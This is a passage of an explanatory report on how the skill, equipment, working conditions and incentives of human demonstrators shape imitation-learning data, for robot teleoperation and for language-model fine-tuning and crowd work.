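The difference mostly disappeared with practice. The success rate of the slow adapters' models rose from 60% after the first session to 86% after a second session on another day, while that of the fast adapters' models rose from 81% to 90%. At 49 positions that nobody had demonstrated, the slow adapters' models improved from 61% to 76%. Some of this improvement is probably regression to the mean. The researchers had sorted people by their first-day scores, so anyone who just had a bad first day would do better on the second without having learned anything.

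Both groups did badly on their first attempts. Sakr and colleagues therefore advise against training on anyone's first demonstrations of a task, however much experience the person reports. This advice is easy to follow when people record for weeks, but harder when a model learns a new task from one to five demonstrations.

### How demonstrators improve

Professional operators keep improving for much longer than two sessions. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* includes the work logs of six operators who controlled robots while watching a flat screen. Over five to seven weeks, their rates rose from about 180–400 successfully handled items an hour to 790–1,030, or 2 to 4.5 times their starting rates. AgiBot's researchers noticed that beginners tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators more often move several together.

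These figures measure output. The researchers did not compare policies trained on the first week's recordings with policies trained on the last week's, so it is unclear how much the demonstrations themselves improved. The operators were also working continuously, and skills can fade without practice.

Practice alone doesn't always help. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025), people demonstrated with a hand-mounted device, which let them move in ways the robot could not copy. Four participants each made 50 demonstrations with a live display showing whether the robot could follow, and 50 without it. Without the display, their movements stayed hard for the robot to copy and varied widely throughout. With it, they started out just as badly but improved. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal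 Feedback* (2026) found that feedback through touch as well as vision helped people stay within the robot's reach and speed limit. The people pressing buttons in the earlier experiment may have improved without any instructions because they were holding the robot's own arm and could feel when it would not go somewhere.

A demonstrator also has to choose which examples to give, which has little to do with steady hands. Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, trained 24 novices to choose better. The novices had to teach a robot arm to get through a flat maze from anywhere in a starting zone. After each demonstration during training, the system tested the robot from 56 starting points and calculated where the robot was least reliable, based on its distance from the goal, its collisions and how far it strayed outside the maze.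 A headset highlighted these places, and the novice demonstrated from there next.

After three such trials, the novices taught the robot without guidance, first in the same maze and then with the task reversed. The researchers divided the share of starting points that the robot could handle by the number of demonstrations it had needed. On the new task, this measure was up to 198% higher than before training. With an improvement of that size, someone who previously needed ten demonstrations to cover 90% of the starting points would need three or four. The study only compared two ways of displaying the guidance, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

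*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) compared novices who received guidance with a control group. Most of the control group changed the direction of their movements between demonstrations but not the size, so their strategy did not improve. The guided novices learned to adjust both, kept this ability over time and used it for other skills. In an earlier experiment with 32 novices, *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (Aoyama and Howard, 2021) found that training the teachers reduced the error in the robot's learned skill by up to 66.5%. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) also found that guidance improved novices' teaching on tasks they had not trained for, and that the robots benefited most on long tasks.

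### What speed leaves out

Speed can be a poor guide to the quality of a demonstration, as a surgical simulation shows. Long, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence with Interactive Simulation Environment for Surgical Robot Learning*, collected 100 successful demonstrations of picking up a needle and moving it to a target from each of three sources. The experts were four medical students trained in robotic surgery, the non-experts were four engineering students who had used the simulator, and the third source was a program that moved the instrument along planned straight lines. The learner first copied the demonstrations, then practised by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from what the demonstrator did.

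| Source of demonstrations | Average steps | Average path | Success after 50 rounds of practice | Success after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 113 | 12.1 cm | 90% | 99% |
| Engineering students | 117 | 12.5 cm | 66% | 87% |
| Program | 109 | 11.7 cm | 43% | 93% |

The program's demonstrations were the shortest and quickest, but the policy trained on them was the worst after 50 rounds. The two groups of students differed by only 4 steps and 4 millimetres on average, but their policies were 23 points apart. An acceptance test based on success, time and distance would have rated all three sources about equally.

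The comparison is a limited test of skill. No practising surgeons took part, and with four people in each group, the medical students' advantage may not have come from their surgical training. The policies also did more than copy the demonstrations. After 100 rounds, the one that had learned from the medical students needed 15 steps, compared with 113 in the demonstrations.

### What flawless demonstrations leave out

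Videos of the needle task suggest one reason for the program's poor start. After 50 rounds, the policy trained on its demonstrations missed the needle in one run and never grasped it afterwards. Policies trained on human demonstrations, whether from medical or engineering students, could try again after a miss. The program followed a planned path, so its demonstrations probably contained few or no second attempts. By 100 rounds its policy had overtaken the engineering students' policy, most likely because it had encountered misses while practising. A policy trained by behaviour cloning alone never gets that practice, so its demonstrations have to include recoveries from mistakes.

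A policy that has learned to recover from mistakes can fail less often than one that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a policy trained on flawless demonstrations misses 10% of its grasps and cannot try again, so it fails 10% of the time. Another policy, trained on clumsier demonstrations, misses 20% of its grasps but has learned to make a second attempt, which also misses 20% of the time. It fails 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, though it takes longer on average.

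But if a demonstrator fumbles and then recovers, behaviour cloning copies the fumble as well as the recovery. Researchers can avoid this by recording only the recovery, for example by starting a demonstration with the nut already crooked in the gripper. Pomerleau did the same for steering by shifting pictures of the road.

Another way is to let a policy make the mistakes and have a person take over to correct them. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience corrected a robot as it learned to hang up mugs. Over three rounds of 25 attempts each, the total share of intervention fell for all three, in one case from 35% to 20%. This suggests that corrections from less practised people can be useful, although the share would also fall if operators became more tolerant of mistakes.

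People who know a task well may skip the steps they would otherwise need to work out what to do. AgiBot's researchers placed a block outside the robot's initial view and asked operators to have it pick up the block with the nearer hand. When operators already knew where the block was, they reached for it directly, and the policy trained on these demonstrations chose the correct hand 53% of the time, about chance. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the resulting policy chose correctly in all 30 trials, and its success rate in moving the block rose from 40% to 60%. The extra movement made these demonstrations longer, so they would have scored worse under a rule that rewarded short paths.

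Skilled people also differ from one another. On the nut task, the lengths of the single experienced operator's demonstrations varied by 20 steps around their average, while those of the experienced pair varied by 46. Adding a second expert can therefore make a set of demonstrations less uniform, which is a disadvantage for a learner that can represent only one method.

Adding weaker demonstrations can raise a policy's success rate. Mandlekar and colleagues added the inexperienced pair's 100 demonstrations of the nut task to the experienced pair's 100. Plain behaviour cloning fell from 59% to 47%, but the policy with memory rose from 66% to 73%. Adding the adequate pair's demonstrations instead gave the policy with memory nearly the same result, 74%.

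However, the set had doubled in size, and nobody tested adding another 100 demonstrations from the experienced pair instead. The closest comparison is the single experienced operator, whose 200 demonstrations brought the memory policy to 84%. So the weaker operators' recordings were better than no extra data, but probably worse than the same number from a skilled operator. Some algorithms try to estimate each operator's expertise and weight the data accordingly. A success signal alone did not help in these experiments. BCQ, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from recordings and their outcomes, fell from 32% to 15% when the inexperienced pair's demonstrations were added to the experienced pair's.

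## Where robot demonstrations come from and how equipment shapes them

A policy learns an operator's skill from demonstrations recorded with equipment such as a controller, a headset or a camera strapped to the forehead. The equipment determines how much of what the person does the recording captures. It can also make people pause, overshoot or reach around whatever is in their way when the task itself does not require it.

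### From a guided arm to a camera on the forehead

The simplest way to demonstrate a movement is to take hold of the robot's arm and guide it. People in the experiments on skill pressed buttons and closed box lids this way. The arm's joint sensors record the motion, so nobody has to convert it from a human body to a robot's. But the camera images may include the person's hands and body, which will be absent when the robot works alone. One person also struggles to guide two arms and several fingers at the same time. The method suits small studies of a single arm better than large-scale data collection.

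Teleoperation records the robot's movements rather than the operator's. According to Potter, its main advantage is that the data closely match what the robot can do, because the robot has already done it. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* reports that recordings at China's largest humanoid training centre, in Beijing, include joint angles and grip force. The main drawback is that operators often can't feel what the robot is holding, so Potter warns that the data may be poor for delicate handling.

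*Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026) reports that the Beijing centre had nearly 200 trainers for 100 humanoids. China had opened more than 70 such centres by the end of June 2026 and was building or planning over 40 more, according to a research report cited in *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (Xinhua, 2026). *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, a Los Angeles Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald, describes a Massachusetts site with 100 robots whose operators are in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston.

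*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that AgiBot's own records cover 207,030 hours of collection. That is about 59 times the 3,500 hours in ABC-130K, which the newsletter Understanding AI calls the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks. Outside researchers can therefore inspect only a small part of what companies train on.

People can record demonstrations without a robot by using hand-held or worn devices. A collector may hold a gripper with a camera on it, or wear a glove or exoskeleton that restricts the hand to robot-like movements. The device records the hand's motion in detail, but unless it has a live display of the robot's limits, nobody finds out until later whether a robot could have made the same movement. The Standard reports that people who tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes while wearing recording equipment earn around 20 yuan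 (about $3) an hour. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that street cleaners have also worn such devices while sweeping roads, so the recordings include their reactions to passing electric bicycles.

Film from a head-mounted camera is cheaper still but records less about the action. It shows what hands do in real homes and factories, but not the force and grip a robot hand needs. Software has to estimate the hand's movements from the pictures and convert them into movements for a robot. Yang reports wages of $5 to $20 an hour in the CNN article *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. Yang also reports that one company, Micro1, had about 4,000 people in 71 countries sending it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. That is about 40 hours each, which fits the company's minimum of ten hours a week. At this rate, they would take less than six weeks to film as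 many hours as AgiBot has collected.

The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years and eventually to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people, according to Rest of World. In India, thousands of factory workers wear body cameras at work. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that many fear surveillance and job losses.

Footage of someone doing their ordinary job differs from footage of chores done for the camera. Rest of World interviewed a woman in Shandong province who films herself doing housework for six hours a day, and whose apartment is now spotless. If she wipes a table that is already clean, the footage shows the wiping movement, but not how a person notices dirt or decides when to stop wiping.

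Recording driving takes almost no extra effort from the demonstrator, and a carmaker can collect the data from cars that customers drive anyway. The driver uses the car's own wheel and pedals, so the recording contains the same kind of action that the policy must produce. It leaves out anything the driver noticed but the sensors did not register, such as a pedestrian's nod, and, as with Pomerleau's van, it contains few recoveries from mistakes. When a car steers itself under supervision, the recording contains human driving only after the person takes over.

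### Programs as demonstrators

Companies would need far fewer people if programs could generate the demonstrations. Understanding AI describes a project at the Allen Institute for AI that generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movements in 94,200 virtual environments. A policy trained on them could do several tasks on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers used only rigid and jointed objects. They left out cloth, rope, food and fitting one part into another because simulators don't yet model these well enough.

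A program never gets tired or bored, but its demonstrations may lack recoveries from mistakes, as they probably did in the surgical needle task. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed did not share the optimism about simulation.

Human demonstrations can also shorten the time a robot spends learning by trial and error. In a simulated experiment from 2017 that the newsletter describes, a robot hand needed 50 hours of practice to learn to hammer in a nail, even with extra rewards for each stage of the task. When it started from 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and learned a better technique.

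### Repetition, quotas and rejected recordings

An operator at Encord, a San Francisco company that sells robot data for up to $1,000 an hour, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. A Los Angeles Times article describes him checking for spills, emptying the mug back into the pot and starting again, hundreds of times. He deletes any attempt in which he spills, so he is the first to judge his own mistakes. If he gets tired and misses a few drops on the counter, the attempt stays in the data as a success.

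Deleting the recordings with spills also removes any examples of how to recover from one. He does vary the task by moving the mug and changing what is on the counter.

The pace is similar at a centre in Wuhan. People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the centre's 40 trainers, whose average age is just over 20, together produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day. That is more than 500 per trainer, or about one a minute if they work eight hours, although a piece may be only a fragment of a task. Other staff then check, clean and label the data.

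Reports differ widely on how much of the work is usable. *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* follows a trainer at a company in Hubei province, and Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a centre in Wuhan with 70 trainers and 46 robots. The lowest figures come from a Reuters investigation of a centre in Liuzhou, published in Khaleej Times as *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026).

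| Report | What the figure refers to | Usable share |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | Film submitted to the company Objectways | About half |
| *Robot "teachers"* | One trainer's eight-hour day | 44% (3.5 hours) |
| Emirates247 | All trainers' hours, if all 70 work every day | 18% (100 of 560 hours) |
| Khaleej Times | An experienced trainer's attempts | 2% (1 in 50) |
| Khaleej Times | A novice's attempts | 0.3% (1 in 300) |

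These shares are not directly comparable, because some are shares of time and others are shares of attempts, and each company decides for itself what is usable. Reuters wrote that a novice "might" get one usable movement in 300 attempts, which sounds more like a rough illustration than a measurement. Mint later repeated the figures, crediting Reuters, so the two reports are a single piece of evidence.

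Mint also retells a South China Morning Post report about a Beijing studio, where a 40-year-old former car-industry worker moved cups and scrubbed surfaces with sensors on her wrist and fingers. The daily target was 160 samples, and the top workers completed over 260. Large screens showed how workers ranked by productivity and accuracy. The woman said washing dishes and wiping tables 200 times a day was already her limit. A day shift paid 120 yuan, about $18, and many workers left after a few weeks.

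High turnover probably lowers data quality, since demonstrators improve with practice and beginners make many of the recordings. Yicai Global's *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* describes hiring through contractors as common, and this practice may make it harder to keep experienced people.

Quotas also discourage the slower but more informative recordings in which an operator first looks for an object. The screens in Beijing also showed accuracy rankings, which may limit careless work, but if accuracy is scored by success, operators would get no credit for looking first. None of these reports compared policies trained on recordings from the start of a shift with policies trained on recordings from the end, so they describe tiring conditions but do not show how much fatigue harms the data.

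### Delay, discomfort and too few controls

A rested, skilled operator can still make a poor recording if the robot responds late. AgiBot's researchers add up the delay between a command and the picture of its effect like this:

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{ctrl}} + T_{\text{proc}} + \max_{i} T_i + T_{\text{video}}$$

*T*_ctrl is the time it takes to send the command, *T*_proc is the time it takes to process it, and *T*_video is the time until the picture comes back. *T_i* is how long body part *i* takes to respond, and the total includes only the slowest part that the task needs. Suppose sending takes 20 milliseconds, processing 40 and video 80, while the arm responds in 60 and the gripper in 150. The total is 290 milliseconds, and a faster arm would not change it because the gripper is slower.

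Smoothing filters are one cause of delay. A filter evens out shaky hand movements by blending each new position with earlier ones, which makes the robot lag behind. AgiBot's researchers found that some filters took less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute but delayed the motion by over 200 milliseconds at certain speeds of movement. An engineer who timed only the software would miss this delay, and a filter added to make recordings smoother could also make them longer.

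To measure how delay affects people, the researchers had operators move a simulated robot's gripper to random positions as quickly as possible. For a target 2 centimetres across, they took an average of about 13 seconds without added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds added and 62 seconds with 800. Each average comes from only ten trials, but the increase is large. Once the total delay was below about 100 milliseconds, people hardly noticed it, and reducing it further helped little.

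With a long delay, the operator notices an overshoot only after it has happened, waits for the picture to catch up and then moves back. The researchers did not train a policy on the delayed movements, but their detour experiment suggests that such a policy would copy most of the extra distance.

The number of controls matters too. A humanoid has a base, a waist, a head, two arms and two grippers, and an operator with only two hand controllers has to switch between controlling these parts. The researchers compared three control arrangements, with 30 runs of each on two tasks. The table gives the median times.

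| Control of the robot's body | Pick up an item and put it on a table behind the robot | Wipe two parts of a table |
|---|---|---|
| Hand controllers for everything | 35.7 s | 27.0 s |
| Software moves the waist | 26.7 s | 19.3 s |
| Software moves the waist, headset moves base and head | 16.7 s | 15.3 s |

The third arrangement was 53% faster than the first on one task and 43% faster on the other, because the operator could approach the object while turning and looking. But it requires a headset. In nine sessions with each device, people worked for an average of about 19 minutes with a headset before reporting discomfort, compared with 62 minutes with a flat screen.

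The headset average excludes the two shortest sessions, of 3 and 8 minutes, which the researchers dropped as outliers. Including them lowers the average to about 16 minutes. An operator on an eight-hour shift would therefore need many breaks or would spend much of the day uncomfortable. AgiBot's researchers recommend screens for long sessions in one place, and headsets for work that involves bending, walking or searching.

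### Stiff arms and shifted joints

A door handle moves along an arc set by the hinge. If the operator's command departs from that arc, a stiff arm pushes against the door and the operator has to keep making corrections, while a compliant arm gives way a little. AgiBot's researchers had an experienced operator try both kinds of control, 30 times per task. With the stiff arm, the operator succeeded in 83% of attempts to open a door, 80% to wipe a whiteboard and 87% to carry a box with two hands. With the compliant arm, every attempt succeeded, and in a typical recording the peak force on the door fell from 120 newtons to 35. Both kinds of control worked every time for stacking blocks.

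The researchers estimate that 18.5% of AgiBot's collection hours went to tasks that clearly need a compliant arm, and another 38.7% to tasks where one would help. So whether the arm is compliant could affect more than half of the recordings.

Faulty sensors can spoil a recording even when the person did everything right. In one experiment, researchers imitated robots whose joint sensors disagree by adding fixed errors to recorded joint angles, in batches of 25 demonstrations. The robot had to pass a test tube from one hand to the other and insert it into a rack. The policy completed this part of the task, which requires precision, in 63% of trials when trained on 100 unaltered demonstrations, and did just as well, at 67%, when 75 of the 100 contained errors. When all 100 contained errors, success fell to 27%, and to 20% if the errors were in opposite directions and cancelled out on average.

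A minority of accurate recordings was apparently enough to make the rest usable, perhaps because the policy could rely more on the camera images. All 30 trials failed when the robot running the policy had faulty joint readings itself. An old collection from many slightly different robots may therefore still be useful if some of it matches the robot that will run the policy.

### What the operator can see and the robot cannot

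A policy may lack a sound or a viewpoint that the demonstrator had. The Los Angeles Times article *Why people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* gives the example of someone who hears a running tap in the bathroom and stops cooking to turn it off. If the policy receives only images, the person walks away from the stove for no visible reason. Similarly, a robot operator may check an object from the side before closing the gripper, while the robot's only camera faces the object from the front and the gripper blocks its view.

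The full results of AgiBot's experiment with a block outside the robot's view show how hard this is to prevent. The researchers compared three ways of collecting demonstrations and tested each resulting policy 30 times.

| What the operator did | Policy chose the nearer arm | Policy moved the block |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Used the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
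| Used the robot's view and searched for the block first | 100% | 60% |

Limiting operators to the robot's view did not help as long as they knew the answer in advance. People who repeat a task hundreds of times a day soon know where everything is, so this problem applies to them too. Moving the objects between attempts, as the coffee pourer does, gives them a reason to look.

A remote operator in another country at least cannot glance around the robot, although distance also tends to add delay.

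The policy chose the correct arm every time but still failed to move the block in 40% of trials. Searching supplied the missing information, but grasping and placing the block remained difficult.

The display can also affect how well people work. In the mug experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, novices succeeded most often when the display showed points instead of a picture of the robot hand and highlighted only those on the thumb and index finger. They rated the mental effort with this display at 56 out of 100, compared with 81 when it highlighted every point and 63 when it showed the whole hand.

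A drawing of the whole hand hides part of the mug behind it, so the operator has to move the hand aside or guess. Showing points instead may have helped by uncovering the mug, but the highlighted points also became brighter near it, and the whole hand did not provide that cue. Two displays had both advantages and differed only in how many points stood out, so the gap between their results suggests that too much highlighting can be a burden. The other fingers moved more than the thumb and index finger in every group, so people had not simply stopped using them. Individual success rates varied widely within these small groups, though.

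Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend choosing the operator's display and the policy's input together. Their main evidence is that demonstrations made with the thumb and index finger highlighted worked better when the policy received the points instead of the full scene. However, demonstrations from novices who had seen the whole hand also worked better with the points, while those made with all points highlighted did not. If matching the display to the input mattered most, these two groups should have shown the opposite results. The evidence for a clear display is stronger. From the same number of attempts, novices with only the thumb and index finger highlighted produced 38% more successful demonstrations than those who saw the whole hand.

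### When software helps the operator

Some systems go further and correct the operator's movements. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built such an assistant, the Residual Copilot, for jobs with less than a millimetre of clearance: fitting a gear onto its shaft, threading a nut and inserting a peg. At each moment *t*, the robot receives the command

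$$a_t = a_t^h \oplus \alpha\, a_t^{\text{res}}$$

where *a^h* is the position the operator asks for, *a*^res is the software's correction and *α* limits its size. The symbol ⊕ means that the system adds the two movements and combines the two rotations.

Training the software with real people would have taken too long, so the researchers recorded less than five minutes of teleoperation and built a simulated stand-in for the operator. The stand-in looks up recorded commands similar to its last one and replays a short stretch of them with small random disturbances. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the software to correct the stand-in, rewarding it for success and penalizing it for pressing too hard, tilting the gripper or making large corrections.

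Twelve novices tried the system on the gear and peg tasks, and four experienced operators tried it on the nut task. With the system, participants succeeded more often, generally finished faster, and reported a lower workload than without it. The researchers then trained policies on gear recordings from five randomly chosen participants and tested each policy 20 times.

| How the two sets of recordings were matched | With assistance: grasped, inserted | Without assistance: grasped, inserted |
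|---|---|---|
| Same number of attempts | 18, 11 | 7, 1 |
| Same number of successes | 19, 9 | 6, 0 |

The second row is more informative because both policies learned from the same number of successful recordings. The assisted recordings must have been better examples, and Sha and colleagues attribute this to steadier alignment and fewer abrupt corrections. The comparison covers one task and a few people, but a difference of 9 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance.

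It is less clear whether these recordings contain only the operator's commands or those commands combined with corrections from software trained in simulation. A policy that copies only the operator's commands will lack the corrections the operator depended on, so a policy that is to work alone needs the combined commands. In the peg task, the software held the gripper steady above the peg, and the person decided when to grasp. A policy trained on the combined commands would learn its timing from the person and much of its precision from the software.

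This should reduce the influence of any one operator's unsteady hands, but any flaws in the software would affect every operator's demonstrations. For example, the assistant works from a vision system's estimate of where the objects are. If that estimate were always 2 millimetres too far to the left, the error could enter everyone's recordings.

The assistance software can also hinder a skilled operator. In simulation, a near-perfect artificial operator scored 0.99 on the peg task without assistance and 0.93 with it, where 1 means the task is complete. On the harder nut task, assistance raised the same operator's score from 0.61 to 0.74.

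Sha and colleagues assumed that people give the same commands with assistance as without it, but they acknowledge that users may adapt. An operator who learns that the software will line up the gear may line it up less carefully. The recordings would still look good, so a company that judged its operators by them might not notice that their unaided work had worsened.

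## Written and on-screen demonstrations for language models

Companies pay people to write example answers for language models because a model that has only learned to continue internet text does not reliably follow instructions. Unlike a robot operator with assistance software, who still has to move the gripper, these writers can leave the whole job to another model, and the result may look better than their own work.

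### Behaviour cloning on text

In **supervised fine-tuning**, a person writes the answer a model should give to a request (the prompt), and the model learns to predict that answer one token at a time. This is behaviour cloning with the same loss as for a robot. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Distribution shift arises here too, because the model predicts from the writer's earlier tokens during training but from its own in use. If it gets a figure wrong in the second line, it has to continue from an error that a careful writer would not have made.

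OpenAI used this method on GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI. They chose people who did well on a screening test of sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and ability to spot potentially harmful text. They trained the contractors, gave them detailed instructions for each task, and answered questions in a shared chat room. The demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts.

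The contractors also ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts for a later stage of reinforcement learning. Any two of them agreed on a ranking about 73% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the people who trained it. These figures for rankings don't show how good the contractors' own written answers were.

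Ouyang and colleagues made 16 training passes over the demonstrations. After the first pass, the loss on held-out examples rose, but people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving. Mandlekar and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between loss and success in robots.

### Hiring experts and recording their screens

Data suppliers now recruit people for their professional knowledge. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. An AI system interviews applicants by video, and a few have to share their screens to show their work. Contractors must install time-tracking software.

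According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, Mercor's network has grown to over 100,000 people, who earn an average of $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements offering up to $400 an hour.

Many of these experts write clinical cases, legal questions or mathematical problems that are hard enough to make the current model fail, and then correct its answer. The correction addresses a mistake the model really makes, but the expert has to know more than the model to write it. Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for the supplier Surge AI. He writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, enters them into the latest ChatGPT and gets the answer within half an hour.

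Some companies collect work that people have already done. OpenAI and the supplier Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and presentations from past and current jobs, according to a Wired report cited in Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI ζητά από συνεργάτες να ανεβάζουν πραγματική εργασία*. People made these files for their jobs, not to meet a data quota, but a finished spreadsheet doesn't show how its author built or checked it.

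Screen recordings show the steps a demonstrator took. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected demonstrations of 22,625 computer tasks from people recruited through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies. Software running in the background on each person's computer recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. It then condensed what could be thousands of signals per task into an average of about 19 steps, each pairing a screenshot with an action such as a click.

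In a screenshot taken at the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a model trained on such screenshots could learn to click wherever the pointer is. Wang and colleagues therefore used the last distinct screenshot from before the mouse began to move.

They also accepted recordings that contained mistakes, because flawless recordings would not teach a model to notice and recover from errors. Reviewers graded each task on its diversity, its complexity and how clear its goal was. A clumsy recording of a complicated task could therefore get a high grade.

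*CUA-Suite* (2026) contains over 10,000 expert demonstrations in 87 programs, totaling about 55 hours of video, or only 20 seconds per task. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) avoided paying for recordings by using videos of computer use from the internet. They trained software to work out each action from the change between one screen and the next, which gave them more than 53,000 demonstrations.

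iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes* describes software that logged Meta employees' clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots while they did their normal jobs. Meta's chief technology officer also wanted AI agents to learn from moments when employees felt they had to intervene. Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and that Meta suspended it after an engineer found that people across the company could access the data. Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the recordings.

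### How a writer's lapses reach the model

A writer's factual error counts as the right answer in the training loss, just as an operator's fumbled grasp does. If a tired writer answers the easy half of a question and ignores the rest, the model learns to do the same. When training averages over all tokens, padding an answer from 100 words to 300 gives it about three times as much weight, much as the slow operators' recordings of the nut task get more weight because they are longer.

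Working conditions probably contribute to such lapses. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems data workers in the United States face.

Writers who follow the same instructions also develop a shared style. If everyone is told to open with a summary and close with a warning, collecting more examples won't remove that pattern from the data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

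A good writer can cause a different problem by knowing more than the model. Suppose a historian looks up the date of an obscure treaty and writes it down. If the model never learned that date, the example trains it to give a definite date without any basis for one. A robot operator who already knows where the block is causes the same problem, and in both cases the demonstration should include the search. A writer who guesses confidently does more harm, because the date may be wrong and a reviewer without the same expertise may not notice.

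The problem is smaller when the writer and the model work from the same text. On tasks such as summarising a supplied document, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The improvement came from training on demonstrations and rankings together.

Few experiments have varied demonstrators' expertise and measured the resulting model. One, *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026), simulated three annotators of differing accuracy, gave each a third of the multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuned language models of three sizes on the answers, which were letters rather than written text. The table shows the models' average accuracy on five sets of questions.

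| How often the three annotators were right | 80 million parameters | 250 million | 780 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 44.7% | 58.0% | 70.7% |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 39.9% | 52.7% | 63.9% |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 37.8% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| 90%, 10%, 10% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 47.1% |

The worst group cost the smallest model 11 points and the largest 24. A more capable model had more to lose from bad examples.

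The average also combines very different results for four-option and two-option questions. With four options, the worst group's mistakes were spread over three wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common, and the largest model's accuracy dropped from 72% to 61% on one such set. With two options, there was only one wrong answer to choose, and it made up 63% of the labels. The largest model's accuracy then fell from 78% to 26%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

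Mistakes by real annotators also hurt model performance. Ghiasvand and colleagues took crowd workers' judgments of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks and kept only those from the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers. With one label per comment, a fine-tuned model reached 84.7%. It reached 92.4% when training also estimated each worker's reliability and gave unreliable workers less influence. These figures may not carry over to written answers, which can be wrong in many more ways than a label can.

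### Paying for a person and getting a model

Workers who are paid per answer have an obvious reason to let a chatbot write the answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often this happened on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid workers $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and received 46 distinct summaries from 44 people.

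To tell whether a person or a model had written each of the 46 new summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT, and on summaries from ChatGPT. In tests it was right 99% of the time. It gave 21 of the new summaries a more than 50% chance of being a model's, and 15 of those a chance of at least 98%, which gives the estimate of 33–46%. With so few summaries, the true figure could be from about 20% to 61%.

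A log of keystrokes supported the classifier. Five workers' summaries had been typed without any pasting, and it classed all five as human.

The same group then tried to prevent workers from using language models on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), they divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. The table gives the estimated share who used a language model.

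| What the instructions asked | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about models | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use a language model and adding an obstacle, such as disabling copy and paste, together cut use by over 40%, but neither the request nor the obstacle did much alone. Disabling copy and paste also removes one of the best signs that someone used a model. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 caught by the strictest checks admitted using one.

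Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, repeated the measurement in July and August 2025 with a short survey about drones. They flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every written answer, or who admitted using a model. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked Prolific users to avoid AI, the number flagged fell from four people in 50 to none, a drop that could be chance.

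Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the estimate of model use to at least 27.5%. However, 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, which suggests that some people will put in no effort if they can't use a model.

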